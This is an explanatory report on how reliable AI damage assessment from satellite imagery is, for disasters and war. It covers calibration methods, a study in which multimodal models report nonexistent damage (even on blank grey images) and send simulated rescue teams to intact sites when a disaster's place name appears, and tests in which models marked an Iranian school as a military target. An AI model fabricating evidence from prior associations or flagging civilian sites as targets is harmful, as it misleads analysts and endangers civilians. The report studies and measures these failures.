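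The team also published examples of failures. One outline, from Microsoft's map of American buildings, misrepresented a large apartment complex. The classifier put a long, narrow factory with no obvious damage in the "un-classified" class, possibly because its training data had few large buildings. It did the same with buildings photographed in the long shadows of early morning or late afternoon. Pilots can avoid these shadows by flying near noon, but they may not be able to choose when to fly in an emergency or a war.

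A companion model for roads did much worse, labelling 35.3% of the road length as damaged when the team expected about 5%. At that rate, at most about 14% of the length it reported could have been correct, even if it found every damaged stretch. The misleading features were mostly visible: dark tar, shadows, overhanging trees, and road lines that ran beside the actual road. These were ordinary false alarms, and the team concluded that the road model was not ready for use.

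### From disasters to war

Chen and colleagues tested domain shift by training models on 13 of BRIGHT's events and testing them on the one left out. ChangeMamba's average score fell from 51% to 39%, and its score on Ukraine fell by about as much, from 47% to 36%. The war was therefore not unusually hard for the model, but the test included only one war, and the training events still included two explosions.

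Even 39% is worse than it sounds, because background and intact buildings make up half of the average. About 83% of the building area in BRIGHT is intact, so a map of the whole dataset that drew every outline correctly and labelled every building intact would score 46% without finding any damage. That figure would differ for each event, but a score of 39% is no evidence that a model can recognise damage in a new place.

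The paper gives two reasons for the drop. The first is that damage looks different from one event to the next, even between two earthquakes, because building materials, street layouts and viewing angles differ. Burning, flooding and shelling also leave different marks. The second is that developers normally train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on labelled examples, but a new disaster has no labelled examples yet. The versions that did best on old events were often not the best on the new one. Labelling one pair of images for training and another for choosing between versions raised ChangeMamba's average from 39% to 43%. Five methods for adapting a different model without new labels gained at most 0.7 points, and one lost 2.4.

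Labelled images of war damage are scarce, which limits the obvious remedy of training classifiers on them. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (Sumyk, Kosovan and Voitsitska, 2026) used 600 image patches, all from the Bakhmut region, to train and test a classifier meant to distinguish fields with shell craters from fields without. Only 68 of the 470 training patches and 22 of the 130 test patches showed intact fields.

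Trained on the real images alone, the classifier was right 84% of the time. Always answering "bombed" would have scored 83%. The classifier recognised only 41% of the intact fields and labelled the other 59% as bombed. The team then used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to make 334 artificial pictures of intact fields, so that the two classes were equal in training. With these added, the classifier recognised 69% of the intact fields, and its overall accuracy rose to 88%.

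That is an improvement on this test set, but the classifier still flagged almost a third of the intact fields as cratered. With 22 intact patches, each one changes the result by 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around 69% runs from roughly 47% to 84%. Craters also appear in 83% of the test patches, which is unusually high. In a district where shells had hit 10% of the fields, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%, meaning about a quarter of the flagged fields would actually have craters. Artificial images cannot fully solve the shortage, because the generator learned from the same 470 patches.

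### Measuring whether confidence is justified

If a classifier's confidence scores always fell on unfamiliar images, analysts could just check the low-scoring reports, but this requires good calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers on general-purpose models for satellite imagery and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts predictions into bands by confidence, compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

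ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in band b and N is the total. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 damage reports.

| Confidence band | Reports | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 12.5 |

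The weighted gaps add up to 18 percentage points, or an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18. The software is overconfident, especially where its scores are highest.

A low ECE does not guarantee a useful system. Software that gave every building in the lightly damaged city a 2% chance of damage would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide where to look. Errors can also cancel within a band, for example if scores are too high in the city centre and too low in the suburbs. ECE also depends on where the tester draws the bands, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it is unreliable on small test sets.

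### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) by a single number, T. T is chosen so that the resulting probabilities best fit a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence.

For a choice between "damaged" and "undamaged", the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or a logit of 2.94. Dividing this by T = 3.5 gives a logit of 0.84, or a confidence of 70%. The same T turns 80% into 60% and 60% into 53%. In the table above, this would cut the ECE from 18 points to about 2. Every report would keep its label and its place in the ranking, so temperature scaling helps analysts judge how far to trust the system but does not make the system better at finding damage.

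The method assumes that the labelled examples resemble the data in use. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 models when this assumption fails, by adding simulated cloud to ordinary satellite and aerial images. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For the models first trained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, with T set on clear images, as a user normally would. Setting aside the least confident predictions for a person to check also helped less as the cloud thickened, because many wrong predictions had high confidence.

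The clouds were artificial and the images did not show damage, so the figures do not apply to a bombed city. Roschewitz and colleagues studied real changes, such as new places and new medical scanners, and found more room for improvement. Averaging several models and adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration examples both helped. But improving calibration on unfamiliar data often worsened it on familiar data.

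A change in the base rate alone can be corrected exactly if the new rate can be estimated. The odds that each report is correct are multiplied by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. A report from the heavily damaged city has odds of 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of being correct. For the lightly damaged city, these odds are multiplied by (2/98) / (40/60), or about 0.031, which gives 27%, the true precision there. The correction fails if damage also looks different, as it usually will in a new war.

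Disagreement between models can expose some confident errors. In *DamageArbiter*, Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026) graded the damage in 2,556 street-level photographs taken in one Florida town after a hurricane, using a small extra model to settle cases where their classifiers disagreed. Accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 75.9%, but their measure of overconfident error fell from 70.6% to 16.5%. They tested the system only on the town where they had trained it.

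### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible grades instead of one grade with a score. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε, and collects n labelled examples that the model did not train on. For each example, the software calculates a misfit score for how badly the model's output fits the true grade, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that grade. A biology paper, *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR--pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift* (2026), gives the standard rule for the cut-off, which is to sort the misfit scores in ascending order and take the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up.

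With 99 labelled buildings and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, then for each new building the software lists every grade with a probability of at least 0.15. A clear case might get "destroyed" alone and a doubtful one "intact or damaged". On average, at least 90% of the lists will contain the true grade, however poor the underlying model is. A poor model produces longer lists, and a list of every possible grade would be useless even though it always contains the true one, so *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also reports the average length of the list.

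The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Houses from a Florida hurricane and houses from a shelled Ukrainian town are not exchangeable. A model that assigns high probability to the wrong grades in the Ukrainian town will still produce short lists, and many of them will omit the true grade.

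Even without domain shift, the guarantee has a weakness because it covers all buildings together. In a city where 2% of buildings are damaged, the lists could leave out the true grade for every damaged building and still include it for 98% of all buildings. Users can set a separate cut-off for each grade, but this requires enough labelled examples of damage, which are the scarcest kind after an attack.

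### SIREN: counting from a list of buildings

An analyst often wants a total, such as the number of homes destroyed in a district. If a model returns only a number, nobody can tell which buildings it counted. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a Stanford University system that separates detection from counting.

SIREN outlines buildings and roads in the earlier image. Small classifiers then estimate whether each building is damaged, destroyed or residential, and whether each road is blocked. To count damaged buildings without a clear road nearby, a short program selects the buildings, keeps those with a damage score above the threshold, removes any within 40 metres of a clear road, and counts what remains. The software stores the result of every step, so a reviewer can see which buildings contributed to the total.

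The team tested it on 1,927 image pairs from 15 disasters. They also tested two general-purpose multimodal models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which received both images and had to return a count. The table gives the average error in the count per image pair.

| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Destroyed homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.895 | 1.132 | 0.366 |
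| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.737 | 1.844 | 0.493 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.970 | 2.996 | 1.810 |
| Always answering zero | 9.305 | 3.265 | 0.591 |

GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on destroyed homes than a program that always answered zero. But the comparison favours SIREN, which had trained on other images from the same 15 disasters, while the two multimodal models had no training for the task. A satellite model that the team trained on the same disasters came much closer to SIREN, with an error of 3.145 for damaged buildings. Gupta and colleagues also tested SIREN and four such satellite models, but not Claude or GPT, on three disasters outside SIREN's training data. SIREN beat all four, with errors ranging from 1.7 destroyed buildings per image pair in the Palisades fire to 8.0 in the Eaton fire.

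When Claude, a multimodal model, was prompted to list the positions of the buildings before counting them, its error on a small validation sample rose by about 18%.

SIREN can report the correct number of damaged buildings even when it marks the wrong ones. If it misses five damaged houses in a scene and wrongly marks five others, its counting error is zero. The team chose the damage thresholds to minimise the counting error, which doesn't penalise misses and false alarms that cancel out. A reviewer who opens the stored list can find the five false alarms.

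Gupta and colleagues warn that errors in finding or grading buildings can carry through into several answers, and that a visible calculation "does not eliminate their errors". If the first step misses an apartment block, the block will be missing from the count of damaged buildings, the count of destroyed homes and every later answer about that street. It will also be missing from the list the reviewer checks, so the reviewer has to go back to the photograph to find the mistake.

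## Multimodal models that report damage when given a place name

A multimodal model can assess damage in a photograph without training on labelled images of damaged buildings. It draws on its other training data, which includes a great deal of text about earthquakes, explosions and wars. That background can help with an unfamiliar type of roof or terrain. It can also lead the model to report damage that the photograph doesn't show, because the prompt names a place where the model has learned that a disaster happened.

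In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models the same photographs and the same question, changing only a sentence that named a place. Without that sentence, the models reported damage in 7.4% of their answers about undamaged scenes, compared with 12.6% when it named the true location. Lead author Hongruixuan Chen also led the work on the BRIGHT dataset, which supplied some of the photographs.

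### One changed sentence

The team collected 240 pairs of photographs from 43 disasters between 2011 and 2024. Most were natural disasters, but the set includes the explosions in Beirut and Bata. In each pair, the earlier photograph shows only intact buildings and the later one shows damage in the same area.

In the main experiment, a model received one photograph and a sentence such as "This is a satellite image of the port of Beirut, Lebanon." The model then had to answer yes or no when asked whether the image showed "buildings that have been damaged or destroyed by a disaster", and to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

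In some runs, the team left out the place sentence. In others, the team named the true place, the site of another famous disaster (such as Lahaina in Hawaii), or a control place with no well-known disaster (such as Marseille, or Kofu in Japan). In another version, the team gave the true place with the month and year of the disaster. The team never stated that anything had happened there. Because the photograph and the question stayed the same, any systematic change in the answers must come from the sentence.

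The table separates the 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, from the 13 proprietary models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

| Place named | False alarms, open-weight | False alarms, proprietary | False alarms, all | Detection rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| True place | 15.0% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 72.7% |
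| True place and date | 23.5% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 77.3% |
| Another disaster's place | 13.1% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 65.4% |
| Control place | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Naming the true place raised the false alarm rate by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.5) and the detection rate by 4.2 points. The models became more likely to report damage in any photograph, but no better at distinguishing damaged areas from intact ones. Naming a control place instead made false alarms rare, but 26 of the 27 models then missed more of the real damage.

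How much the extra false alarms matter depends on the base rate of damage. Suppose an analyst asks about 1,000 scenes, of which 20 contain damage. If the prompt names no place, the models, at their average rates, would produce about 14 true reports and 73 false ones. If it gives the place and date, they would produce about 15 true reports and 212 false ones, and precision would fall from 16% to 7%.

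Individual models differed a great deal.

| Model | False alarms, no place | False alarms, true place | False alarms, place and date | Detection rate, no place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.2% | 34.3% | 54.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.7% | 36.2% | 54.1% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9.9% | 28.1% | 51.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.5% | 8.9% | 13.3% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% | 7.7% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
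| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 44.2% |

When given the place and date, GPT-6.1 Sol reported damage in more than half of its answers about intact scenes. It had also made larger counting errors than the other general-purpose model in the SIREN test. The place name had little effect on Claude Haiku 5.5, but that model missed over 40% of the real damage. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 89% of the damage and still had fewer false alarms than most of the models in the table when given the place and date.

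The effect also varied by disaster. Giving the place name raised false alarms by 28.6 points for southwestern Haiti, which had an earthquake in 2021, and by 25.9 points for the port of Beirut. At the other extreme, it lowered them by 2.9 points for one disaster.

### Before-and-after pairs and blank images

Disaster-mapping agencies and battle damage analysts normally compare images from before and after an event. Chen and colleagues tested models on 137 photographs of areas that had come through a disaster intact, each checked by three experts. When the models saw only the later photograph, naming the place raised false alarms by 5.6 points. When they saw both photographs, it raised them by 16.9 points, and all 27 models showed an increase. The effect was larger with both photographs even though comparing them ought to reduce false alarms, because a model can see that the buildings have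 not changed.

Adding the earlier photograph did not protect against this kind of error, and the experiment does not show why the effect tripled. Two photographs in date order may suggest that something happened between them, and the model may then infer from the place name what it was. The model might also interpret differences in light, season or viewing angle as damage.

Adding the place name also raised the models' estimates of the percentage of buildings damaged in intact scenes, by 3.0 percentage points on average. Among the twenty models that could draw boxes around damaged buildings with reasonable accuracy, the share of intact scenes with at least one box rose by 10.0 percentage points for open-weight models and 1.9 for proprietary ones. A box looks like precise evidence to the person who receives it, even when the building inside it is undamaged.

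The team then replaced the photograph with a plain grey square. Given the place and date, the models reported damaged buildings in 9.2% of answers, compared with 0.8% without them. For an image of random noise, adding the place and date raised the rate from 0.7% to 12.8%. These are hallucinated detections in the strict sense, because a grey square contains no shadow, debris or odd-looking roof that a model could mistake for damage.

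The team asked the models, without showing them an image, whether a new photograph of the place would most likely show damage, and the models answered yes 80.3% of the time. When shown a real photograph of intact buildings, they reported damage 23.9% of the time. The photograph had a large effect, but it often did not override what the models had learned from text.

The question was about what the image showed, so the only correct answer for a grey square is no. There is a reasonable argument for letting the place name count, because damage was likely in the port of Beirut in August 2020 and an assessor who ignores base rates will make mistakes. But using the place name also causes trouble when somebody combines the answer with other evidence. An analyst who knows that aircraft attacked a depot uses the photograph to find out whether the attack damaged it. If the model reports damage partly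 because of information about the attack, the analyst counts the same fact twice.

### Sending rescue teams to intact sites

Chen and colleagues also asked the models to make simulated decisions about 21 of the disasters. In one task, a model saw a single site and chose between no action, monitoring, an inspection team and a search-and-rescue team. The request labelled the site with the disaster's location, a matched control place or a neutral sector label. When the site was intact, the models sent a team 7.8 percentage points more often under the disaster's place name than under the control name.

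The other task asked the model to send one search-and-rescue team to one of two sites, one intact and one damaged. For the 2013 tornado in Moore, Oklahoma, for example, one site was labeled Moore and the other Blue Springs, a city in Missouri. The researchers swapped the names between requests and also swapped the sites' left and right positions. The models sent rescuers to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when it had the name of the place the disaster struck, and 26 of the 27 models showed this difference.

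This second result is more worrying than a higher rate of yes answers, because the model was shown a damaged site next to the intact one and had only one team to send. Choosing the intact site left the damaged one without help.

### What the models had learned about each disaster

The researchers tested each piece of information separately to find out which caused the effect. The country, the GPS coordinates and the date each changed false alarms by less than 2 points. The place name raised them by 6.5 points, averaged over three wordings of the question, and the name of the event, such as "2020 Beirut explosion", raised them by 14.2. For proprietary models, a place and a date together had more than twice the effect of the event's name, even though they include no reference to a disaster.

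Coordinates have a weak effect, so a request could identify a target by coordinates or a reference number instead of by name. This would probably remove part of the problem, though the model may still infer the location from the image.

The team then kept the place name and moved the date by up to two years in either direction. In a separate text-only test, all 13 proprietary models were good at identifying whether a disaster had already happened by a given date. Their false alarms did not rise for dates they classified as before the disaster. False alarms jumped at the date of the disaster and declined over the following 24 months, roughly as if the models were factoring in rebuilding. Some open-weight models that were less accurate about the dates had peaks exactly 12 months before and after the disaster, which suggests that they had linked the place with a month but not with a year.

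If learned text causes the false alarms, better-known disasters should produce more of them. For ten open-weight models, Chen and colleagues calculated a knowledge score from three text-only tests. The first measured how strongly a model connected a description of the disaster with the right place. The second compared the probability the model gave to the opening paragraph of the disaster's Wikipedia article with the probability it gave to a copy with the wrong place and dates. The third consisted of five factual questions.

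The effect of naming the place and date had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the knowledge score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly. Its correlation with the number of deaths was weaker, at 0.26. The effect was largest for Beirut. Across 17 models from three families, the effect was 11 points larger with each tenfold increase in model size. When the request was translated, the effect was 10.6 points in languages with large Wikipedia editions, such as French and Arabic, and 2.1 points in languages with small ones, such as Hausa and Amharic.

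The most convincing evidence comes from tests on four disasters in 2025 and 2026, including an earthquake in Venezuela and floods in Nepal. The team tested each model only on the disasters it did not recognise. In open-weight models, the false alarm rate fell from 5.9% to 3.6% when the team named the place and date of the unfamiliar disaster. It reached 23.7% when the team labelled the same photographs with the places and dates of famous disasters. The labels affected proprietary models less, with rates of 1.4% without a label, 3.5% with the unfamiliar disaster and 7.3% with the famous ones.

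### How the place name changes the answer

The team could examine the internal workings of the ten open-weight models that it ran on its own computers. These models turn the photograph and the text into tokens, small units such as a patch of the picture or part of a word, and process them in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Here the photograph came first, followed by the place name and the question, and the model formed its answer at the last position.

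The researchers tested whether a place name degrades the information the model extracts from the photograph. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish damaged scenes from intact ones using only the model's internal activations at the last position. The probes had an AUC of 0.86 both with and without the place and date. The pattern of attention from the question to the photograph also hardly changed. This shows that the visual information was still there, although a probe cannot show how much of it the model used.

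Next, the team blocked attention to the place name and date in the nine models where including them had increased false alarms. Blocking it only at the last position, where the answer forms, changed the false alarm rate by at most 1.9 points. Blocking it for the words of the question as well reduced the rate from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% these models produced with no place named. So the place name first affected how the models processed the question, which then affected the answer. Most of this effect occurred in the middle layers and almost none in the last third.

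The researchers measured the influence through the log-odds of a yes, which is the logit from the previous section:

shift = ln(p_yes / p_no) with the place and date − ln(p_yes / p_no) without them

Counting changed answers understates the influence of the place and date, because a model can move towards "yes" and still answer no. If the place and date add 1.5 to the log-odds, a model that gave "yes" a probability of 10% now gives it 33% and still answers no, while one that started at 35% rises to 71% and reports damage. In the nine models, the place and date pushed the log-odds towards "yes" for 80.5% of the intact scenes but changed the answer from no to yes for only 22.0%.

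If this account is right, the error arises when the model weighs the image against what it has learned, so sharper photographs and better image processing alone will not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues could not look inside the proprietary models, which may work differently. They also did not test the cause more directly by removing a model's knowledge of a disaster to see whether the effect disappeared.

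### Guessing that a photograph shows a war zone

Leaving out the place name may not be enough, because models can often guess a location from the picture. The team tested this with 204 photographs of residential areas in 34 countries. Three experts confirmed that none showed visible damage. In separate requests that did not include a place name, the team asked each model where the photograph was from and whether it showed damage.

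The researchers classed a country as conflict-affected if fighting involving a state had killed at least 1,000 people there in any year from 2014 to 2023. When open-weight models wrongly placed a photograph from another country in a conflict-affected one, they reported damage 19.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they placed such photographs in countries outside this group. Ukraine accounted for 58% of the misplacements into conflict-affected countries, including some photographs from Canada and North Korea.

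This correlation could also arise because a run-down street leads a model both to guess Ukraine and to report damage. A dry climate was more strongly associated with false alarms than the guessed country was. Models reported damage in 45.7% of responses to photographs of Khartoum, and recolouring the photographs to look like Rotterdam made almost no difference.

Another experiment avoids the difficulty by naming a country in the request. Open-weight models reported damage in 12.8% of responses when no country was named. Naming a country without a recent major war reduced this to 3.3%, and naming a conflict-affected country other than the true one raised it to 15.0%. For proprietary models, the corresponding figures were 7.4%, 4.9% and 8.2%. A country's association with war therefore affects the answers, but in this experiment naming a peaceful country lowered the rate of damage reports more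 than naming a conflict-affected one raised it.

### Hallucinations in other satellite tasks

Two other benchmarks cover a wider range of errors in satellite and aerial images, such as wrong colours, invented ships and misread land use. Neither focuses on damage, and both tested older models.

*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng et al., 2026) divides hallucinations into five categories. Two cover the whole image's attributes, such as whether it is in colour, and its type of scene. The other three cover whether objects exist, what they look like and how they relate to one another. Errors about the whole image can cause errors about objects. In one example, a model mistook a black-and-white image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings where there was farmland.

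The benchmark has 2,023 questions, some deliberately misleading. One kind asks for the position of a ship in an image that has no ship. Experts scored 300 answers from each of seven models and judged 36% to 69% of them free of hallucination, depending on the model. The researchers also trained a small model to do this checking automatically, but compared with the experts, it overestimated the reliability of all seven. It judged 71% of LLaVA-1.5's answers free of hallucination, while the experts judged 53% to be.

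*Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RSHBench, a benchmark of 371 image-question pairs. It separates factual hallucinations, such as a wrong object, attribute or position, from logical ones, such as an invalid inference or a conclusion that goes beyond what the image supports. Models must write out their reasoning, and any unsupported statement in the reasoning or the answer counts as a hallucination. GPT-4o hallucinated in 47% of cases, Claude 3.7 in 56% and the worst model in 61%.

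These percentages measure something different from the much lower 7.4% in the place-name study. In RSHBench, a model can give the right answer and still fail because of one wrong remark along the way, while the place-name study counts only a wrong yes or no. RSHBench also used three AI models as judges. Liu and colleagues calculated how often each judge agreed with the other two, counting only cases where those two agreed with each other. The rate was at least 90% for two judges and 79% for the third, but this leaves out many of the hardest cases.

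Liu and colleagues attribute many hallucinations to a failure to find a small object in a large image, or to see it clearly enough. The model then answers from what usually goes with the words in the question. Their remedy, RADAR, uses the model's attention to select and enlarge the relevant part of the image. It reduced one model's hallucination rate from 49.9% to 38.8%. It would probably do less about false alarms caused by a place name, since the models in the place-name study still held the visual information needed to tell damaged scenes from intact ones.

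### Safeguards and their costs

Chen and colleagues tried most of the obvious remedies on models given both the place and the date. Without a remedy, giving both raised false alarms by about 14.5 points in most of the comparisons. The table shows how much of that increase remained with each remedy.

| Safeguard | Effect remaining | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use only the image | 3.3 points | Detection rate down 21.3 points |
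| Withhold damage reports with confidence below 95 | 4.0 points | Detection rate down 20.8 points; 26.2% of cases unanswered |
| Ask five times and require the same answer | 13.0 points (from 13.1) | 17.3% of cases unanswered |
| Take a majority vote of all 27 models | 12.3 points | 27 models for every image |
| Withhold answers that change when the place appears | None, by design | 16.5% of cases unanswered |
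| Let the model consult a damage detector and weigh both | 6.0 points (from 16.2) | Detection rate down about 4 points |

Instructing the models to use only the image and ignore anything they knew about the location reduced the effect, but mainly by making them report less damage of every kind. Allowing an "unsure" answer lowered detection by 20.0 points, and asking the model to criticise its own answer lowered it by 14.6. Telling the model to answer carefully made the effect slightly larger.

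Zhou and colleagues had more encouraging results with a similar instruction, which warned models that a question might mention things that were not in the image. The warning raised the share of answers free of hallucination by 4 to 7 points in three models. But this share is calculated over all questions, so it could rise even if a model became worse at finding things that were in the image.

Confidence scores did little to separate false alarms from correct detections. The median score was 85 out of 100 for false alarms caused by the place and date, and 90 for correct detections. A cut-off high enough to remove most of the false alarms also removed many correct detections.

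Voting among the models lowered false alarms by 6.5 points when no place was named, which eliminated most of them. It did little about false alarms caused by giving the place and date, because many models had learned about the same disasters and made the same errors. Asking one model five times was no better, since it mostly gave the same answer.

A conventional damage detector does not have this weakness, because it was not trained on text about the disaster. When the researchers gave the models the share of buildings that SKAI, a building damage classifier, had classified as damaged, the effect fell from 14.5 to 8.2 points. But even when they supplied the true share, naming the place and date raised false alarms by 6.6 points. A system in which the language model gives the final answer can therefore override a correct result from the detector.

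Further training on satellite and aerial images had mixed results. Giving the place and date raised false alarms in GeoChat by 44.0 points compared with control places, six times the effect in LLaVA-1.5, the general model it was built from. In the expert scoring by Zhou and colleagues, 44% of GeoChat's answers were free of hallucination, compared with 53% of LLaVA-1.5's. Another specialised model, TEOChat, was less affected by place names than the model it was built from, but detected 30.0 points less real damage.

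The most practical option for an analyst may be to ask the model about each image twice, with and without the place name, and to examine any image for which the answers differ. In the experiment, the analyst would have had to examine about one image in six. This check would not catch false alarms that occur in both versions, including those that arise because the model guesses the location. American doctrine already allows "unknown" as an entry, so a system does not have to answer every time.

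### From disasters to bombed targets

Applying these findings to battle damage assessment is an inference. The study used optical photographs of disasters and did not test radar images or a long series of images. No human analyst reviewed the answers or the simulated decisions. The team generally set reasoning effort to low where a model offered the choice, so more reasoning might give different results.

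The inference is plausible because requests for battle damage assessment are likely to name a place, the analyst compares images from before and after an attack, and the place is often in a country that the models associate with war. It is weakened by the fact that a model's training data will not include yesterday's air strike, since in open-weight models the effect disappeared for disasters they did not recognise. However, military software might supply the missing knowledge by adding the strike report to the request. Chen and colleagues did not test systems that look up recent events, but their result for event names suggests that such a report could have a strong effect.

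If the effect does carry over, its direction would depend on the place. A model would tend to report damage to intact targets in a famous, heavily bombed city and to miss real damage in a village that rarely appears in the news.

An ordinary accuracy test could fail to reveal the problem on the first section's list of 1,000 planned targets, 900 of them damaged. At the study's average rates with no place named, the models would miss about 284 damaged targets and wrongly report damage at 7 of the 100 intact ones. With the place and date, they would miss only about 205, and total errors would fall from 291 to about 226. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that naming the place had helped, even though the number of intact targets reported as damaged would triple from 7 to 22.

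### A school next to a military complex

Multimodal models can also make mistakes earlier, when identifying targets. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of part of Minab in Iran. A primary school there stands beside a military complex. Many of the models marked the school as a target. American forces had bombed the school in February 2026.

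EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) describes a test of 14 models using images from 2024 and 2025, before the strike. Given a plain request, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, did not mark it in any trial.

The 69% figure measures how consistently a model made one mistake at one location. It does not measure how often the model would misidentify schools elsewhere. Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy, and these figures are not accuracy scores, since a model that marked nothing would also have avoided the school. The figures also do not show why the models marked it. The complex next door is visible in the images and may have caused the error, which would make this an ordinary false alarm.

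The result still has some bearing on military practice, since Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that large language models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. It also suggests that a model's performance on one task poorly predicts its performance on another. GPT-6.1 Sol had the most false alarms of any proprietary model in the damage study but never marked the school in response to a plain request. Claude Opus 5.5 had far fewer false alarms but marked the school in most of its trials.

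## Experiments on whether people follow a machine's wrong identification

A false report does harm only if somebody accepts it. Several research groups have tested how people respond to wrong advice from a machine. Their experiments used pictures of aircraft, videos of armed strangers and proposed air strikes, so the results apply to battle damage assessment only by analogy.

To measure automation bias, a researcher needs to know the right answer and what the person would have answered without the machine, because an analyst who accepts a false report might have made the same mistake alone. Some of the best-known studies establish only one of these, which partly explains why their results seem to contradict each other.

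### Who changes an answer after advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

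After most answers, the survey offered advice from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so an algorithm described as extensively tested was wrong as often as one described as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, experience and exposure. The estimated rate rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, or beginners' overconfidence. In their explanation, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know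 a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to doubt it.

The curve is fairly shallow, and few participants were near the top of it. Only 25 of about 9,000 got both knowledge questions fully right. A bigger problem is that the figures count helpful and harmful switches together, though changing an answer is often sensible. Someone who misidentified an aircraft and switched after receiving correct advice was using the advice well. The figures therefore show who responds to AI advice, but not who is misled by it.

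Many participants also had little skill at identifying the aircraft. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. A participant who was guessing would do no worse by taking someone else's guess. Participants switched after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and about one point less often for each extra practice aircraft they had identified correctly.

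### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, examined wrong and right advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who volunteered from a compulsory course for a tiny amount of credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

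The main analysis uses only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones participants could not see a feature they needed to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias when a participant switched to the algorithm's wrong identification. The public did this in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%.

These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The paper's statistical model uses only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. Its estimates are 18.2% for the public (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and 8.3% for the cadets (4.4% to 12.1%).

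Even those rounds include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they agreed with the algorithm from the start and had no right answer to give up. The last three rows of the table show the estimated effect of leaving these people out, assuming that half the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
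| Switches to the algorithm's wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| First answers right, judging by practice | 52% | 77% |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice | about 35% | about 10% |

By this rough estimate, members of the public gave up a third of their correct answers when the algorithm contradicted them, and cadets gave up a tenth. The practice rounds had no time limit, so first answers were probably less accurate in the test, which would make both shares higher.

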